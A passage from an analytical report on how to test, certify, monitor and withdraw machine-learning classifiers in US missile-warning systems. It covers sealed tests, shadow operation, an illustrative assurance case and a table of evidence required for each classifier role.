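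The third step allows 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. If the 52,000 images were spread evenly, each combination would have about 30, which is fewer than one for each of the 43 types of sign. Some combinations may be impossible, but the data are still thin. The result in the last step also depends on an artificial scale, so somebody has to show what density of real fog corresponds to 0.5.

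A plume classifier would need a similar derivation. STRATCOM could start from the number of launches that operators are allowed to miss in a year and derive a detection probability for each satellite and season. The first step would be harder than for the car, because engineers can estimate how many stop signs a car will pass but not how many attacks a warning system will face.

### Military controls and nuclear policy

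STRATCOM has its own controls for missile warning, to which civil standards do not apply. The 2011 instruction that Hayes analyses puts one office in charge of the warning system's architecture and procedures, and configuration control boards and operations review boards help that office prevent uncoordinated changes. STRATCOM also certifies the data from infrared satellites for strategic and theatre warning. A new classifier at the Colorado station would presumably need approval through the same process.

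That process may not test what matters about a learned classifier. STRATCOM evaluates theatre warning with ten measures of effectiveness, which are withheld from the released document. The examples Hayes gives mostly concern speed, such as how long a report takes to reach its users and how much warning time remains. A classifier could improve all of these speed measures while mislabelling more launches.

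Broader guidance on testing military AI is recent. The US National Academies' 2023 study *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems for the Department of the Air Force* found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI. In December 2024 the Pentagon issued DoDM 5000.101, a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Both cover military AI in general, so an authority would still have to choose the error rates and test conditions for missile warning.

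The Pentagon's request for a tool to combine data on missile threats shows how the government could buy a classifier before it has enough evidence that the classifier is reliable. The Defense Innovation Unit expects companies to demonstrate their tools in an unclassified environment, which probably excludes the most useful recordings of foreign missiles. If the government decides that a prototype has succeeded, it may award a production contract without another competition. Which classifier enters service could therefore depend on how the government defines success for the prototype, so it should settle that definition before the demonstration.

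US policy on AI in nuclear command mostly concerns human control. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" means the promise covers warning as well as launch. A statement of policy in the defence authorisation act for 2025 focuses more on launch. It says AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of orders and the requirement for positive human action to carry out a president's decision. A UN General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, adopted in December 2025, also called for human control and oversight of such systems.

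These texts rule out a machine that launches weapons on its own. They set much weaker limits on warning, because they specify neither an error rate nor what the human must be able to check. An officer who approves a fused verdict without seeing the sensor data would arguably satisfy the phrase "in the loop". Civil regulators have recognised this weakness, and EASA (2026) writes in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that placing a human in the loop "is not enough". It asks for a workable role with training, alerts and a way to override the system.

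### A worked fragment of an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It contains that claim, the parts it breaks into, evidence for each part, and rebuttals, which are reasons the claim might still be false. ISO/PAS 8800 requires such an argument. The fragment below, with invented numbers, concerns a classifier that ranks tracks on an operator's display.

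| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On the listed satellites, operators who use version 4 of the classifier will look at no fewer than 97% of single launches within 30 seconds. |
| Argument | An operator will do so if the software keeps the track, the classifier ranks it on the first screen, and the operator looks at everything on that screen in time. |
| Evidence that the software keeps the track | A machine-checked proof that the ranking program never deletes a track |
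| Evidence about the ranking | A sealed test in which all 299 independent launches appeared on the first screen |
| Evidence about the operators | Timed trials in which operators looked at all 149 launches on the first screen within 30 seconds |
| Rebuttal: a new satellite enters service next spring | The display will leave its tracks unranked until testers have data from it. |
| Rebuttal: hundreds of launches would not fit on the first screen | No evidence answers this, so the claim covers only single launches. In a salvo, the display returns to its old order. |

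The 299 launches show that the classifier puts at least 99% of launches on the first screen, and the 149 trials show that operators look at at least 98% of those in time. Together, the two kinds of failure affect at most 3% of launches, which gives the 97% in the claim. Each result has a 5% chance of being wrong, so confidence in the claim is at least 90% if the proof holds and the trials resemble real work.

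The claim originally covered all launches but now excludes new satellites and large attacks, more because of the rebuttals than the test results. If the people who write the case also want the classifier to enter service, they may leave out the rebuttals that would restrict it most. The authority should therefore ask a separate team to look for rebuttals, and should refuse the classifier if a serious rebuttal has no answer and the claim cannot be narrowed to avoid it.

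The first item of evidence is a machine-checked proof, which shows that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers. Another program checks each step of the proof. These proofs used to take a great deal of human work. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI models can now write many such proofs, with far less human work.

Warning systems could use such proofs for the software around a classifier. A proof might show that data marked as an exercise can never reach a live display, as exercise data did in 1979, or that the display always returns to its old order when someone withdraws the classifier. It would assume that the hardware works and that someone has marked the exercise data correctly.

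Proofs about the classifier itself are much more limited. EASA wrote in 2024 that formal methods for neural networks appeared to be limited to local evaluations, which check how a network behaves close to particular inputs. Even a complete proof needs a mathematical definition of the property, and developers use a classifier because nobody can write a definition that separates every real launch from every harmless heat source. A proof therefore cannot show that the training data match the world.

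### Sealed tests and shadow operation

An independent body should run the first admission test on recordings that the developers have never seen. The body needs access to classified data, people who understand the sensors, and a budget that does not depend on whether the classifier passes.

The body should also limit the number of attempts. If developers submit 20 inadequate versions of a classifier, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Detailed feedback increases this risk because developers can use it to fit the test. EASA warns that correcting the data or training after a poor result may invalidate the test set, so the body needs a reserve of recordings for later versions.

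The next stage is shadow operation on live data. The warning system's ground stations already have a similar arrangement. Hayes describes two sites that can process satellite data at the same time, although only one can be prime. A classifier could run at the other site without changing what operators see.

A year of shadow operation would cover every season and about 78,000 candidate events at the Space Force's current rate. It would reveal false alarms, delays and software crashes that a test on recordings might miss. Analysts should examine every case where the classifier and the existing method disagree, and a random sample of cases where they agree, since both may be wrong. Operators must not see the classifier's results, because their reactions would affect the records that analysts later treat as the truth.

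Under EASA's latest draft, civil aviation systems could also gather real-world data in "shadow operations" to support an approval, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft. But shadow operation does not show how operators would react to the classifier, which is the main question for the next stage.

### Advisory use and monitoring

In advisory use, operators see the classifier's output while the older method keeps running. They should be able to switch to the older display at once. They should also regularly work whole shifts without the classifier, because the older method can't serve as a fallback if they can no longer work with it alone. EASA expects developers to assess whether a system will make its users lose skills, and to preserve those skills through training and practice.

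Supervisors need to notice when conditions change. A filter that passes 20% of about 214 candidate events a day should pass about 43. If the events are independent, the daily number will almost always be between 25 and 60. A number outside that range is a reason to check for a worn sensor, unusual weather or a change in upstream software. In practice, false tracks come in clusters, so supervisors should set the range from a year of shadow operation instead of this simple calculation.

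A stable number of alarms doesn't show that the classifier still detects launches, because nobody notices a missed launch unless another source reports it. Announced launches can serve as regular checks. STRATCOM's instruction already sorts domestic and cooperative launches by whether its sensors will probably detect them and whether they could become reportable events, so supervisors know when to expect a detection.

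This check is slow, however. If the detection probability falls from 0.99 to 0.90, the classifier still has a 35% chance of detecting all of the next ten launches. At five known launches a month, two months could pass without a miss. Supervisors should therefore also replay recorded launches with simulated changes, such as a dimmer plume, whenever a sensor's behaviour changes.

### Retraining and withdrawal

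Each retrained version needs another sealed test, because retraining can repair one error and introduce another. A network compressed to run on different hardware also needs a new test, and EASA also expects developers to assess this change. Testers should compare the old and new versions case by case. Two versions may each detect 98 of 100 launches but miss different ones, and the two new misses would not show up in the overall detection rate.

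Companies and buyers have reasons to want faster updates, and DIU favours bidders who can automate deployment, monitoring and retraining. Automation can make those steps more reliable, but new versions should not reach operators automatically. EASA's concept paper rules out learning in service and calls for strict version control, so that only tested and approved versions reach users. In a war, an opponent may change tactics faster than an authority can retest the classifier. Operators would then have to restrict the old version to conditions where it still works, or withdraw it.

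The authority should write the conditions for withdrawal before the classifier enters service, when nobody is under pressure to keep it running. They could include:

- an input condition outside the tested range, such as a new satellite;
- a missed launch that the existing method detected, until analysts explain it;
- a rate of alarms or unfamiliar inputs outside the range set during shadow operation;
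- signs that someone has altered the training data, the software or the sensor feed;
- a change to the sensor's own processing that nobody has tested with the classifier.

The first condition should switch off the classifier only for the affected data. A shift supervisor should be able to withdraw it completely without permission from the developer or a senior commander, but only the body that approved it should be able to restore it.

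Withdrawing a classifier could itself cause alarm. NORAD treated an unexplained sensor outage in a crisis as a possible sign of attack, and a sudden message that "the missile classifier has failed" might have the same effect. Theatre warning units must already report any change in capability that lasts more than two minutes, along with its cause and the expected time of recovery. A notice about the classifier should follow the same rule and also state whether the sensors are still working. An opponent might deliberately trigger a withdrawal, so the older method must be good enough to use in a crisis.

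### Proposed evidence for each role

EASA would match the evidence to the risk and to how much people rely on a system. An AI tool may need no separate qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does need one if people rely on the output without that check. The table applies this principle to the six roles. It is a synthesis of the standards and test results, and no authority has adopted it.

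| Role | Minimum evidence | Fallback | Refuse if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faulty sensors | A sealed test on past faults and a year of shadow operation | Technicians' existing checks | Its reports can disconnect a sensor automatically |
| Removing clutter | A sealed test on at least 299 independent launches with none lost, results for each satellite and region, a red-team test for hidden launches, and a year of shadow operation | The unfiltered display | Operators cannot recover a removed track, or can no longer work without the filter |
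| Drawing attention | The same tests, plus timed trials in which operators find unflagged launches as quickly as before | A normal scan of all tracks | Operators stop looking at unflagged tracks |
| Typing a missile | Results for missile types withheld from training, a tested "type unknown" output, and a red-team test with disguised missiles | The flight path and sensor data | The label can change the calculated impact point |
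| Combining sensors | Tests of each sensor's classifier, a measured rate of shared errors, and trials in which officers catch planted errors | Separate reports from each sensor | It replaces the separate reports, counts as another confirmation, or gives a verdict on whether an attack is under way |
| Issuing a warning without review | None that testers can collect | Officers and existing procedures | Always |

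How soon a clutter filter can meet its requirement depends on which count of real launches is correct. The Space Force's published figures imply about five a month, so collecting 299 would take five years. At Hayes's rate of at least six missiles in a quiet shift, it would take weeks, although many would be similar short-range missiles from the same few places. Archived recordings could shorten the wait if the developers have not already trained the filter on them.

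The last row follows from the number of harmless cases that testers would need. In the earlier example with 10,000 events a year, a classifier that issued warnings alone would have to raise no more than about one false alarm in a thousand years, or one in 10 million events. Showing that it meets this limit at 95% confidence takes about 30 million independent harmless cases without a false alarm. Collecting them would take 3,000 years, and they would still come from peacetime.

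The row on combining sensors also allows a narrower but useful task, in which a program matches an infrared report with a radar report of the same object. Testers can check these matches on ordinary launches.

### Objections to the table

Supporters of faster adoption can argue that the table is too strict. A filter that removes 70% of false tracks would spare operators about 4,500 a month, and until it is adopted, tired operators may overlook a real launch. The current methods, which produce 1,200 false tracks for every real event, may never have passed the tests proposed here. Rejecting a classifier for a weakness that the current methods share would be a mistake.

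EASA's latest draft responds to a similar complaint. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could have its required assurance level lowered by one step, except where a failure would be catastrophic. Warning authorities could adopt part of this idea by giving the existing method the same sealed test as the classifier. Suppose the two methods disagree on 11 launches, with the classifier detecting ten and the older method one. If the methods were equally good, the chance of the classifier doing at least that well would be 12/2,048, or about 0.6%. A direct comparison can therefore justify replacing a poor method on the evidence of fewer launches than the table requires, if the classifier also raises no more false alarms.

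That is a good reason to relax the requirements for clutter filters, which operators can reverse and testers can compare on ordinary data. It does not justify doing so for attack assessment, because neither method has faced a real attack and a comparison would have to rely on simulated ones.

Critics can also argue that the table is too lax, because people who have no time to question advice will in effect let it make the decision. In a submarine attack that leaves the president at most three minutes, an "advisory" assessment may be the only one anyone considers. Calling the system advisory would then reassure the people who approved it without changing the outcome.

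This objection is stronger because it concerns the crisis the system exists for. The authority can partly answer it by judging the classifier's role from how officers act in timed trials, rather than from its official description. If officers accept nine out of ten planted errors, the classifier's output effectively determines the decision, and the authority should apply the rule for warnings issued without review. The trials would probably understate the problem, because no exercise can reproduce the pressure of an apparent nuclear attack.
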